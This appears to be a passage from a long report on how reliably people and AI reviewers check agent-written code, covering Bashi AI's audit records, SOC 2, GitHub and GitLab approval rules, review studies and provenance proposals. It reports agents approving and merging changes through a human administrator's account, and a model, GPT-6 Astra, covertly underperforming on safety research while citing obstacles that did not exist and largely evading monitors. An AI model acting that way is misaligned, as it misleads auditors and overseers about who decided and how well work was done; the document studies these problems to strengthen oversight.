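Bashi AI is one small company with one repository, and full enforcement lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record, managed the two engineers who answered the survey, and wrote the paper with Claude's help. The company plans to release its analysis scripts and summary figures but not the transcripts, so outsiders won't be able to repeat the matching.

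The 27% figure therefore isn't an estimate for other companies. It would be zero for a team whose agents never submit approvals, and could be much higher for a team that delegates more. The finding that the records are ambiguous is easier to generalize, because it depends on how GitHub stores approvals. Any GitHub user who lets an agent approve through a personal account will produce records with the same ambiguity.

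Manji argues that agents made existing weaknesses matter more often but didn't create new kinds of failure. People have long shared credentials, ignored written rules and relied on scripts that read the wrong status.

### What SOC 2 asks

Bashi AI was preparing for SOC 2, an examination of how a service company protects its customers' data. An independent accounting firm evaluates the company's controls and writes a report that the company can show to clients. arc42's *SOC 2*, an entry in a software quality reference, notes that the result is a report, not a certificate.

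The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Under criterion CC8.1 of the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), a company should authorize, design, document, test, approve and implement changes to its software, data, infrastructure and procedures. A 2022 revision did not change the criteria themselves (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*).

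CC8.1 doesn't require approval by a second person. AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion. For CC8.1, these include approving changes before they take effect, having a process for emergencies, and having a process for choosing configuration values. The last would cover the ordering company's missing `ORDERS_PER_MINUTE`.

Accounting firms differ on whether these points are requirements. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* says that the 2022 points introduced new control requirements and that separation of duties should keep people from approving or testing their own work. AAFCPAs (2023) describes the points as considerations, not criteria. AICPA's text supports AAFCPAs' reading, since it says the points highlight "important characteristics" of a criterion. A company can therefore choose its own control but has to give the auditor evidence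 that the control works. Bashi AI chose approval by an account other than the author's.

No auditor has examined Bashi AI's evidence yet. Manji expects an auditor to test the changes that reached production. By 16 October, these included 43 of the 71 changes with agent-submitted approvals. For each of the 43, the auditor would find an approval from the technical lead's account on the right revision, followed by a merge with passing tests. The auditor would probably conclude that the lead had approved the change personally, because nothing in GitHub's record indicates that an agent submitted the approval.

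The transition period would look worse, because 17 merges into the protected branches lacked the required evidence. Thirteen received approval afterwards, and four never did. Manji expects an auditor to judge these merges under the emergency provisions, where a late approval under a recorded procedure is a different finding from no approval.

An auditor might also object that one account could approve changes, merge them and alter the rules. That would be a weakness even if no AI agent used the account. The criteria cover it separately from CC8.1, in guidance that companies should consider least privilege (giving each user only the access they need) and segregation of duties when they grant access.

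Three days after the study ended, agents were still using Manji's account. The company planned to give the agents their own identity before the audit and to tell the auditor about the approvals they had submitted.

### Rules for agents on GitHub and GitLab

GitHub and GitLab have begun to write approval rules specifically for agents. These rules depend on the platform knowing that an agent is involved.

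On GitHub, an AI reviewer's approval can count toward the number of approvals a pull request requires, if an administrator allows it. Copilot's reviews used to be only advisory, as Microsoft's *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* explains. Since September 2026, GitHub has offered Copilot approvals that count, as a preview feature that is off by default. An enterprise owner can keep the feature off throughout the enterprise, and a repository administrator can limit it to certain files. Every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready, but the assessment alone doesn't count as an approval.

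GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. A few days later, GitHub announced that Copilot could approve pull requests, and it mentioned no exception for those written by bots. If none exists, a repository that requires one approval could accept a change that Copilot both wrote and approved.

**Can the person who requested an agent's change approve it?** Suppose an engineer asks Copilot's coding agent to write the order limit. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the engineer can approve the resulting pull request, but that approval doesn't count, and another reviewer has to approve it. Without this rule, engineers could get around separation of duties by approving changes they had asked Copilot to write.

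GitHub also applies a control before review. By default, when Copilot pushes a change, automated workflows don't run until a person allows them, because they can have access to secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators remove this step to get test results faster.

GitLab treats the person who starts an agent as the author of the agent's merge request, so its default rule against self-approval applies to that person. GitLab's *Composite identity* explains that, for compliance purposes, asking an AI system to write code is equivalent to writing it. A guide for GitLab's developers, also called *Composite Identity*, adds that if the agent were the author, the person who started it could bypass the rule by approving the change.

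The agent uses a token that combines the person's identity with that of its own service account, so the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. Recent versions of GitLab record its actions in the audit log under the agent's name, "on behalf of" the person. Bashi AI's records don't make this distinction, and even if they did, they wouldn't show whether a person had examined a particular change.

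GitLab's arrangement doesn't cover the chat agent that developers use on GitLab's website and in their code editors. It also may not stop an engineer who schedules an agent from approving the agent's changes, because scheduled agents run without a person's request, so the rule has no requester to exclude.

Two GitLab proposals would change the platform's approval rules in opposite directions. *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits* would let a company require a second human approval for code written by agents. *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review* would let GitLab's AI reviewer approve merge requests.

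None of these agent-specific rules would have caught the 71 approvals at Bashi AI, because the sessions used a person's ordinary login. GitHub's general option requiring someone else to approve the most recent push might have blocked some of them. In those cases, Manji's account had approved the pull request and also made the last push, which updated the branch from the main branch. Manji hasn't tested whether GitHub would treat such an update as a push that needs a new approval.

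## How closely are agent-written changes reviewed, and what does review catch?

From 3 October, every change that entered Bashi AI's main branch had an approval from a second account, though nobody knows who decided to approve some of them. Many public projects have far less on record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in popular GitHub repositories (those with at least 100 stars).

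| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| Agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| People and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

People visibly took part in 15.9% of these pull requests. The other 84% had no recorded review or only reviews by agents. In the paper's text, the share of reviewed pull requests in which both people and agents took part is 40.34%, but the paper's counts, 4,034 out of 12,975, give 31.1%.

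Maintainers may have carefully read some of the pull requests in the first row without commenting. The researchers counted a pull request with no comments as unreviewed even if someone had silently approved it. The 15.9% can overstate careful review because it includes people who wrote only "looks good to me" or told an agent to fix a formatting error. The study also doesn't separate merged changes from abandoned ones, so it can't show how much unreviewed code entered these projects.

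Duma and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same repositories and found that people took part in 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The low overall figure may therefore have more to do with the projects in which agents are active than with people neglecting agents' code in particular. However, about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

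Review rates look much higher in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which covers only merged pull requests in open-source AI projects and counts any formal review by a person other than the author. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use had such a review. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter. By mid-2026, people reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from these accounts.

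The number of human review comments per thousand changed lines also fell in these projects. By June 2026, it was at 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. This may reflect less attention, but regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code, so the rate would have fallen even if reviewers had written as many comments as before.

AI products review some agent-written changes. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests on GitHub and found an AI review on 248,641 of them (8.8%). They found fewer than a hundred such reviewed pull requests in the first quarter of 2025. In 208,145 pull requests, the same product wrote and reviewed the code, most often GitHub's Copilot. The first AI review typically arrived within minutes. The data covered only reviews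 by AI products, so people may have reviewed some of these changes too.

All these studies identify people by their accounts. If an agent reviewed a change through its user's account, as happened at Bashi AI, the studies would probably count that review as human.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using review records that private companies rarely share with outsiders. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The average developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

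The total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the company moved much of the work to AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

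Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that quality held up, because reverts are a weak measure of hidden faults.

Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem. Nobody would revert the change with the missing order limit until a customer's script ran out of control, and the SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for months. Even after noticing a fault, developers often repair it with a new change and leave the old one in place. The researchers looked for such repairs and found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. They had no data on which files each change touched, so they couldn't link a fix to the change that caused the problem.

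Growth also makes the share of reverts look better than it should. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes in March and reverts 20 of them in April. If it also merges 1,000 changes in April, reverts are about 2% of that month's changes. If it merges 2,000, they are about 1%, although the March code was just as bad. At the company, reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but the number of pull requests rose faster.

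### What developers say, and what they do

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 202 who answered the question, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agent-generated code. About half (51%) found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. The researchers recruited participants through social media and a paid survey platform, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

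About half of the respondents (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. Of that group, 61% often let an agent perform at least one kind of action, such as running a powerful command or reading a file of passwords, without looking closely at the request. These actions may not appear in the diff, so a second reviewer who reads only the pull request could miss them.

Reviewers also report being stricter with AI-written changes. Another survey, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), asked 239 practitioners to compare how they review human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of these, 64.9% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. If they couldn't resolve a doubt in time, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

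Records of actual reviews show reviewers becoming less cautious. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests over seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later part. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their latest reviews than in their first. In the same repositories, approval of human-written changes fell during this period.

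Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, with reviewers starting to approve by reflex after approving many harmless changes. They acknowledge that the agents may also have improved. They argue that reviewers who had simply gained trust would have kept inspecting the code as closely. However, a drop in comments is weak evidence that reviewers inspected the code less closely, because careful reviewers would also have less to comment on if the code had improved. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing which changes were faulty.

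### Tests with known faults

Some experiments start from changes whose faults the researchers already know. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 90 changes that agents had written to solve real problems in Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests of a widely used benchmark, but stricter tests and a later check against the official solutions showed that 55 were wrong.

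Three Claude models of different sizes then reviewed every change. They could read the project's code and run their own tests, but they had no internet access and couldn't see the official solution. The researchers varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers:

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong changes accepted, out of 55 | Correct changes rejected, out of 35 |
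|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 |

More effort helped, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes. If one in six changes submitted to a project is wrong, which is about the rate for Django changes in the benchmark, then 83% of the changes that enter the project without a reviewer are correct. With Opus reviewing at high effort, 91% of the accepted changes are correct.

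The experiment may make the reviewers look worse than they are. An AI model judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original problem report may not have asked for the behavior that the strict test checks. It found only six cases in which the report clearly required that behavior. Some of the "missed" faults may therefore be reasonable readings of an unclear request.

AI reviewers did better on defects that researchers had planted. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test with 65 defects, such as invented values, planted in scientific software. Automated checks stopped 18, and an AI reviewer caught between 31 and 46 of the remaining 47, depending on the model. The reviewer also rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 changes without planted defects. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected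 the most changes without planted defects, though most of their objections pointed to real weaknesses in the code or its tests.

A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer that rejects everything catches every fault. The detection rate also depends on the kind of fault. One set of tests had already missed the Django faults, so the obvious ones had been excluded.

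Controlled evidence about people is harder to find. Rahman and colleagues summarize an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label named a human or an AI as the author. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, even though reviewers in surveys say they are stricter with AI-written code. None of these experiments tested people and AI reviewers on the same faults, so they don't show which reviews better.

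### The Linux "hypocrite commits"

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested the Linux kernel's human reviewers without telling them, by sending patches under false names. Each faulty patch, which they called a "hypocrite commit", appeared to fix a small problem but would have introduced a more serious one. By their account, they revealed the fault whenever a maintainer responded favorably, so that no bug would enter the kernel.

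The researchers argued that the experiment showed how an attacker could get vulnerabilities past open-source reviewers. Kernel developers objected that they hadn't agreed to take part and that the researchers had wasted volunteers' time. In April 2021, a senior maintainer stopped accepting contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

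The two sides also disagreed about the result. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported in May 2021 that kernel developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch, and concluded that review had worked. But the board was judging its own community, and developers can ignore a patch without finding its fault. The researchers also sent too few patches to estimate a detection rate.

The board's report also contains better evidence. Developers rechecked 435 earlier commits from people at the university, most of them sincere attempts to improve the kernel. They found that 39 commits accepted by the kernel's reviewers were wrong and still needed fixing.

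### When two reviewers miss the same fault

If one reviewer misses too much, a company can add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same things. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of faults and therefore misses a fraction *q* = 0.4. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given fault is

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

and 16% of faults get through. If both have exactly the same blind spots, the second reviewer catches nothing new, and 40% get through. Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they always coincide. Then

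P(both miss) = *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*) = 0.16 + 0.24*ρ*

| Correlation *ρ* | Faults that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 1 | 40% |

Reviewers with complementary strengths, such as a security specialist and a database specialist, can have a negative correlation and miss even less than 16%.

Misses can coincide because the reviewers think alike, or because they lack the same information. Suppose that a quarter of all faults depend on something outside the pull request, as the order limit depends on the production configuration, and that no reviewer can see them. Each reviewer catches 80% of the rest, which again makes 60% overall. Even if the two work independently, the share that both miss is

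0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.28

This is the same as a correlation of 0.5. Adding reviewers beyond the first two would never bring the figure below 25%, but showing one reviewer the production configuration might.

Suppose the ordering company's agent and its AI reviewer run on the same model. The agent checks its own work before it opens a pull request and fixes the faults it recognizes, so the reviewer gets mostly faults that the model tends to overlook. The reviewer catches 60% of faults in general, but it could catch a much smaller share of these. In the extreme case, the agent leaves 40 faults out of 100 and the reviewer catches none, whereas an independent reviewer with the same 60% detection rate would have caught 24.

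The extreme case is unrealistic, because when reviewing code, a model can recognize mistakes it made while writing it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small tests of how well Claude reviews code from its own model family. Each test used five short functions with one planted bug apiece. When the bugs were textbook ones, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years, Claude found all five in every run.

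By contrast, detection of bugs that only someone with specialist knowledge would notice ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function. One function used the wrong method to estimate rates between known points. In all five runs, Claude raised a different concern and declared the calculation correct. The code looked normal, and nothing in it indicated which method the business expected. Detection rates also ranged from 0% to 100% in a further test with reviewers from several model families. Changing the model affected detection of some bugs, but it doesn't give the reviewer a business rule that nobody has written down.

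Running the same reviewer again may add very little. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews at high effort, and all 20 verdicts stayed the same. With so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as 16%. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) found that adding a second review pass raised the score on planted defects from 14 to 22 out of 24 in one setup, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for the fact that the 24 results came from only eight cases.

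Nobody has yet measured *ρ* for agents and reviewers in everyday use. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb couldn't calculate it from their 208,145 same-product reviews because GitHub's records don't include which changes were faulty or which models the products ran on. The product name doesn't identify the model, since two products can share a model and one product can use several. They found that three of four products wrote more comments, on average, on pull requests from the same product than on those from others. This doesn't suggest that products approve their own work without scrutiny, but the number of comments doesn't show whether they found the real faults.

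### When an agent covertly does worse work

Apart from the Linux patches, the faults described so far were mistakes. An agent can also do worse work than it is capable of without saying so. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that employees had seen its model GPT-6 Astra give up on working solutions and cite obstacles that didn't exist.

OpenAI compared matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost no gap. The model tended to do weaker work on tasks it had ethical doubts about, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI argued that an open refusal would have been right for many of these tasks. The gap widened during reinforcement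 learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behavior. A code reviewer would also have trouble noticing it, because a diff shows the solution the agent submitted, not the better one it abandoned. The submitted code may even be correct. A gap between 10% and 16% shows up only when someone compares results across many matched tasks, and a reviewer sees one pull request at a time.

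The finding concerns one model and one kind of research, so it isn't evidence that agents hold back on ordinary business software. But it adds a reason to doubt a reviewer that runs on the same model as the author. If training has given a model a tendency to do certain work badly without saying so, a second copy may have the same tendency when it reviews that work. OpenAI's comparison measured how well the model did the tasks, but didn't test how well it would review another copy's attempts.

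## What would make an approval of agent-written code mean more?

An approval on GitHub shows that an account accepted a particular revision. It doesn't show whether a person made the decision, what the agent did while it wrote the code, or how much harm the change can do if the decision was wrong. Each of these problems has proposed solutions, but most exist only as designs or prototypes. The exception is staged release, which large companies already use to limit the harm.

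### Separate accounts for agents

At Bashi AI, agents approved and merged changes through people's accounts, so nobody can tell who made many of the decisions. Manji recommends giving each agent role its own account. The ordering company's coding agent might open pull requests as `order-agent`, while a second agent comments on them as `review-agent`. GitHub's records would then show which program took each action. Manji cites another software project that made this change in October 2026 after finding the same problem.

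The company has to set up the accounts and manage their credentials. It also has to remove people's credentials from the machines where the agents run. If an engineer is still logged in to GitHub's command-line tool there, an agent can keep acting as that engineer.

Giving agents separate accounts can also weaken review if the company changes nothing else. On GitHub, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. GitHub doesn't accept approvals from a pull request's author, so two agents that share an account can't approve each other's work. With separate accounts, one agent could write a change and the other could supply the required approval.

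### Approvals that only people can give

To prevent this, Manji suggests a CODEOWNERS file that lists only people and a rule requiring a code owner's approval. Agents can still review and comment, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule. The company would also leave Copilot's approvals off, or allow them only for files such as documentation.

A merged change then shows that a listed person's account approved it. That person may be the one who instructed the agent, because GitHub would treat `order-agent` as the author rather than the engineer who directed it. GitHub blocks such approvals for its own Copilot agent, but a company's other agents may need an additional rule. The company could require two people to approve every agent-written change, as SLSA's highest source level does when the author isn't a trusted person.

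The main drawback is the time it takes people. Agent sessions submitted 86 approvals of colleagues' changes through Manji's account in three working weeks. Under the new rule, Manji would have had to give about six a day in person. The problem is much bigger at larger companies. Anthropic reports that its merges per day have grown more than tenfold, and Manji cites Anthropic's figure of over 30,000 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight hours each. A company of that size would have to reserve human approval for its riskier changes, and a person or an automated system would have to decide which changes are riskier.

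Some of the review work is also repetitive. Of the 106 approvals that GitHub dismissed at Bashi AI because of a later commit, 29 were dismissed only because the branch had been updated from the main branch. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took almost no effort and added little.

### Decisions that agents can't record

An approval from a listed person's account shows that person's decision only if no agent can use the account. An agent could write "approved on the lead's instructions" in a review, but this would be the agent's claim. Manji therefore proposes recording the decision through a channel that agents can't use, such as an approval from an account that no agent can access. A company could strengthen this by asking the reviewer to confirm each approval on a separate device.

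An approval record shows that a person accepted a particular revision at a particular time, but not how carefully they read it. Manji suggests that teams write down what an approval means. For the Bashi AI engineer who used review agents, approval meant having checked the agents' findings, not having read every line. A reviewer who wants a correction first should request changes instead of approving with a condition.

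The definition could also say what reviewers should check. Both of Manji's engineers said their reviews had helped most when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One of them took a new test that had passed in the automated checks, ran it five times and saw it fail three times. For the order limit, the useful evidence outside the diff was the production configuration. If approval had meant "I confirmed that every setting this code reads exists in production", the reviewer would have had a reason to look there.

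All these rules depend on the branch protection settings. Manji proposes that agents keep permission to open, push and merge, but that only people can change the settings. An agent then can't suspend the review rule for ten seconds, the way a script at Bashi AI did, but emergency exceptions have to wait for a person. People can still turn off the rules, so Manji also recommends logging every change to them, including who or what made it and why.

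Bashi AI had tried very little of this by the end of the study:

| Recommendation | Status at Bashi AI |
|---|---|
| Merge scripts check the specific required test on the head commit | In use |
| Recalculate regularly whether each merge had a valid approval and test | Done once, for the study |
| Separate accounts for agents | Proposed |
| Approval from a code owner who is a person | Proposed |
| Only people can change branch protection | Proposed |
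| Someone else approves the most recent push | Proposed |
| Every review and merge names the agent session behind it | Proposed |

The company planned to adopt the proposals in the last five rows before its audit. It has no results from them yet.

### A signed link between a commit and its sessions

None of these rules preserves what the agent did. A reviewer sees four lines of code, but not the instructions the agent received, the files it read or the alternatives it rejected. Kainan and Hershman propose a record called Agentic Process Evidence, which links a commit to the agent sessions that produced it:

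1. A collector records each session, including the prompts, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results.
2. Once the commit exists, the collector uploads the logs and signs an in-toto statement that names the commit and the digest of every log.
3. A registry stores the logs and the statement.
4. Before a merge or deployment, a gate checks the signature, confirms that the statement is about the right commit and compares the logs with their digests. It then applies the company's policies.

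For the order limit, with made-up values and simplified field names, the statement might contain:

```text
subject:        git commit 4be1c07a…
process type:   code development
provider:       coding tool, version and model
session logs:   log 1, sha256 e20d55b8…
                log 2, sha256 03fa917c…
context:        development guidelines, sha256 6ab8d4f1…
requirement:    limit each customer to 100 orders a minute
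owner:          ada@ordering-company.example
reviewers:      ben@ordering-company.example
result:         COMPLETED
```

An investigator can trace a commit to the sessions, models and tools behind it. If the company learns that an attacker compromised one of its agents' tools, it can also find every commit from a session that used that tool.

Some policies only require comparing fields, for example to check that the model is on an approved list. Others are written in ordinary language, such as "the agent followed the architecture guidelines". For these, an AI model reads the logs and issues its own signed verdict, which can be wrong like any other AI review.

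The proposal comes from JFrog, a company that sells software for storing and checking build files. The paper describes the components but doesn't report using them. As with other attestations, the signature doesn't show that the log is complete or true. If an agent runs where the collector can't record it, its session is missing from the log. The collector can also record something false. In the proposed design, the gate therefore blocks any commit that has no evidence, and the agent's tools can't access the logs or the signing key. A company using this design still has to trust the collector.

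The reviewer field needs the same caution because it is optional and holds only a claim about who reviewed the work. In the paper's main example, the commit's owner is also its only reviewer, so even a complete and accurate record doesn't necessarily show that a second person was involved.

The paper recommends signing a statement about the commit on the main branch, because developers often rewrite earlier commits. But the main-branch commit may not exist until the merge, in which case the check has to wait until the build or the deployment.

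### Soei and the unchecked last edit

Session logs can also show whether an agent tested its work before it stopped. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) describes a prototype that treats an agent's "done" as a claim and looks for separate evidence of a check. Khan and K S tried it on 45 sessions in which Copilot worked as an agent in the code editor VS Code. The sessions came from Khan's computer at the chipmaker Intel and were recorded between April and October 2026.

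They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. Of the 893 episodes in which the agent edited code, the prototype found no check after the last edit in 224, or 25.1%. Khan then inspected 30 episodes with each label. The "unchecked" label was right in 25 cases and the "checked" label in 29, which gives a corrected estimate of

0.251 × 25/30 + 0.749 × 1/30 ≈ 0.234

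or 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a check. The first version of the prototype gave 42.1% because it did not count informal checks, such as loading the changed code to see whether it failed. Agents in these sessions mostly checked their work by running it, and formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks. The prototype detects that a check ran but not whether it passed, so an episode that ends with a failed test counts as checked. It also doesn't detect checks that the developer made by hand.

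The figure describes one developer's use of one product. It also doesn't measure how much untested code reached a main branch, because a later episode or the pull request's automated tests may have covered the same edit.

Soei stores its findings in a ledger, a list in which the hash of each entry *eᵢ* also covers the hash before it:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*)

Changing an old entry changes every later hash, and the prototype detected an entry that the researchers had altered. Someone who controls the whole ledger could recalculate all the hashes, so the company should keep a copy of a recent hash outside the ledger.

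The ledger leaves out the text of prompts, commands and files, partly for security. The raw logs contained strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of the 45 sessions. Agentic Process Evidence calls for logs as complete as possible, so a company that adopts it would have to protect any secrets in them. Soei's ledger avoids that risk and takes up a fifth of the space, but an investigator couldn't use it to learn why an agent hadn't allowed for a missing setting.

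### The Assurance Spine

Once a company has tests, reviews and session records, it needs a rule for what they add up to. Koch's limits on what each source of evidence can establish are part of such a rule, a design called the Assurance Spine. For a piece of evidence *e*, the pipeline credits only

credited(*e*) = claimed(*e*) ∩ permitted(source of *e*)

and the change can proceed only if the credited properties together cover everything the company requires. Suppose the company requires a test of the order limit with production settings and acceptance by an authorized person. A review agent that asserted both would establish neither, because its permitted list contains neither. The agent's own test wouldn't satisfy the first requirement either, because it used the test server's settings.

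Koch also grades how independent a reviewer is:

| Class | Who checks the work |
|---|---|
| I0 | The same agent, in the same session |
| I1 | An agent that starts fresh, without the author's context |
| I2 | A separate reviewer, with requirements and tests that the author can't change |
| I3 | An authenticated party that can't change the work, the policy or the criteria |
| I4 | A separate qualified person, team or organization |

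A second AI model doesn't reach I3 just because it has a different prompt or comes from another developer. Manji's account at Bashi AI wouldn't reach I3 even when Manji used it in person, because it could change the branch protection rules. The classes describe what a reviewer can see and change. They don't measure whether two reviewers miss the same faults, which two copies of one model could do even in separate roles.

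The pipeline records each decision and its reasons in a "gate receipt". If someone grants an exception, the receipt lists the result as waived instead of passed. Each approval covers one exact artifact and one action. In its last check before a deployment, the pipeline also verifies that the approval is still valid and unused.

Someone has to write the requirements and maintain the list of what each source may establish. Koch proposes measuring the added delay, the reviewers' time and how often the gate wrongly accepts or rejects a change, but has no such results yet. The design doesn't protect against wrong requirements or a dishonest decision by an authorized person.

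| | Agentic Process Evidence | Soei | Assurance Spine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it addresses | Which sessions produced this commit? | Did a check run after the agent's last edit? | Is there enough valid evidence for this merge or deployment? |
| What it stores | Full session logs and a signed statement | A list of events without their content | Each decision and its reasons |
| Can it block a change? | Yes | No, it only observes | Yes |
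| Evidence so far | A design | A prototype, tried on one developer's sessions | Reference code that passes its own tests |

### Limiting the harm after approval

Even if approvals stay as reliable as they are now, more changes will bring more failures. In *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, the monitoring-software company Honeycomb describes using AI to raise its merges from about 30 to 74 on its busiest weekdays. Its incidents grew roughly in proportion.

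In a staged release, a company first sends a new version to a small share of its servers or customers. It watches for abnormal error rates and other signs of trouble, and extends the release only if it sees none. If it does see any, the system can automatically roll back to the previous version.

An outage on 5 December 2025 at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, shows the difference gradual release can make. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they turned the tool off through a configuration system that reached every server within seconds. This second change triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, in which the code looked up a value that didn't exist. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's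 web traffic began to return errors.

Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident three minutes after the change, and service recovered after 25 minutes. The loss was equivalent to

0.28 × 25 = 7 minutes

of the whole network's traffic. Had the second change gone to 1% of servers first, and had engineers taken just as long to reverse it, the loss would have been about 0.07 minutes, or four seconds.

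Another sudden change had caused an outage of about two hours and ten minutes in November, according to Cloudflare (2025). The company has since built a system that releases configuration in stages, with monitoring and automatic rollback. Free customers of one product now receive changes first. Cloudflare believes these and related measures would have prevented both outages. But both outages began with attempts to deal with a security problem quickly, and a staged release leaves some customers unprotected for longer.

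Cloudflare also reviewed how its programs handle missing or unreadable configuration. The programs now keep the last working version if possible, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". Otherwise, they either "fail open" and carry on with reduced functionality, or "fail closed" and stop. The ordering service's code fails open, because it accepts every order if the limit is missing. Production has never had a working value to fall back on, so the safe choice is to fail closed and not start.

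**Would a staged release have exposed the missing limit?** If the customer's broken script was still running and its orders went to one of the first servers, a monitor that counted orders per customer would have shown the fault at once. But suppose that the customer had repaired the script, and that such a script turns up about once a month. If the first stage covers 1% of customers for an hour, the chance that one of them has a runaway script in that hour is about

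0.01 × 1/720 ≈ 0.000014

or 1 in 72,000. The release would look healthy and spread to everyone. Rolling it back later wouldn't help, because the previous version had no limit either.

A deliberate check would work much better. Right after each deployment, a monitor could send 101 orders within a minute from a test account and raise an alert if the service accepted the last one. The company would have to make sure nobody packed and shipped those orders, and somebody would have to think of the check first.

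Narrow permissions limit the harm from a fault even if nobody notices it. At some of SolarWinds' customers, a firewall that blocked outgoing connections stopped the attackers from using the backdoor. The ordering company could similarly set its database to accept at most 100 orders a minute from one customer, whatever the service's code does. The company would then have to keep two limits consistent. Permissions also can't prevent harm through actions that a program needs to perform, such as accepting orders.

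### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback restores the program but doesn't reverse what the program did. In 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital made a mistake while deploying new code that activated a defective old function. According to the US financial regulator, the SEC, the firm's system sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Stopping the system couldn't undo the trades already made, which left Knight with several billion dollars in unwanted positions. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million.

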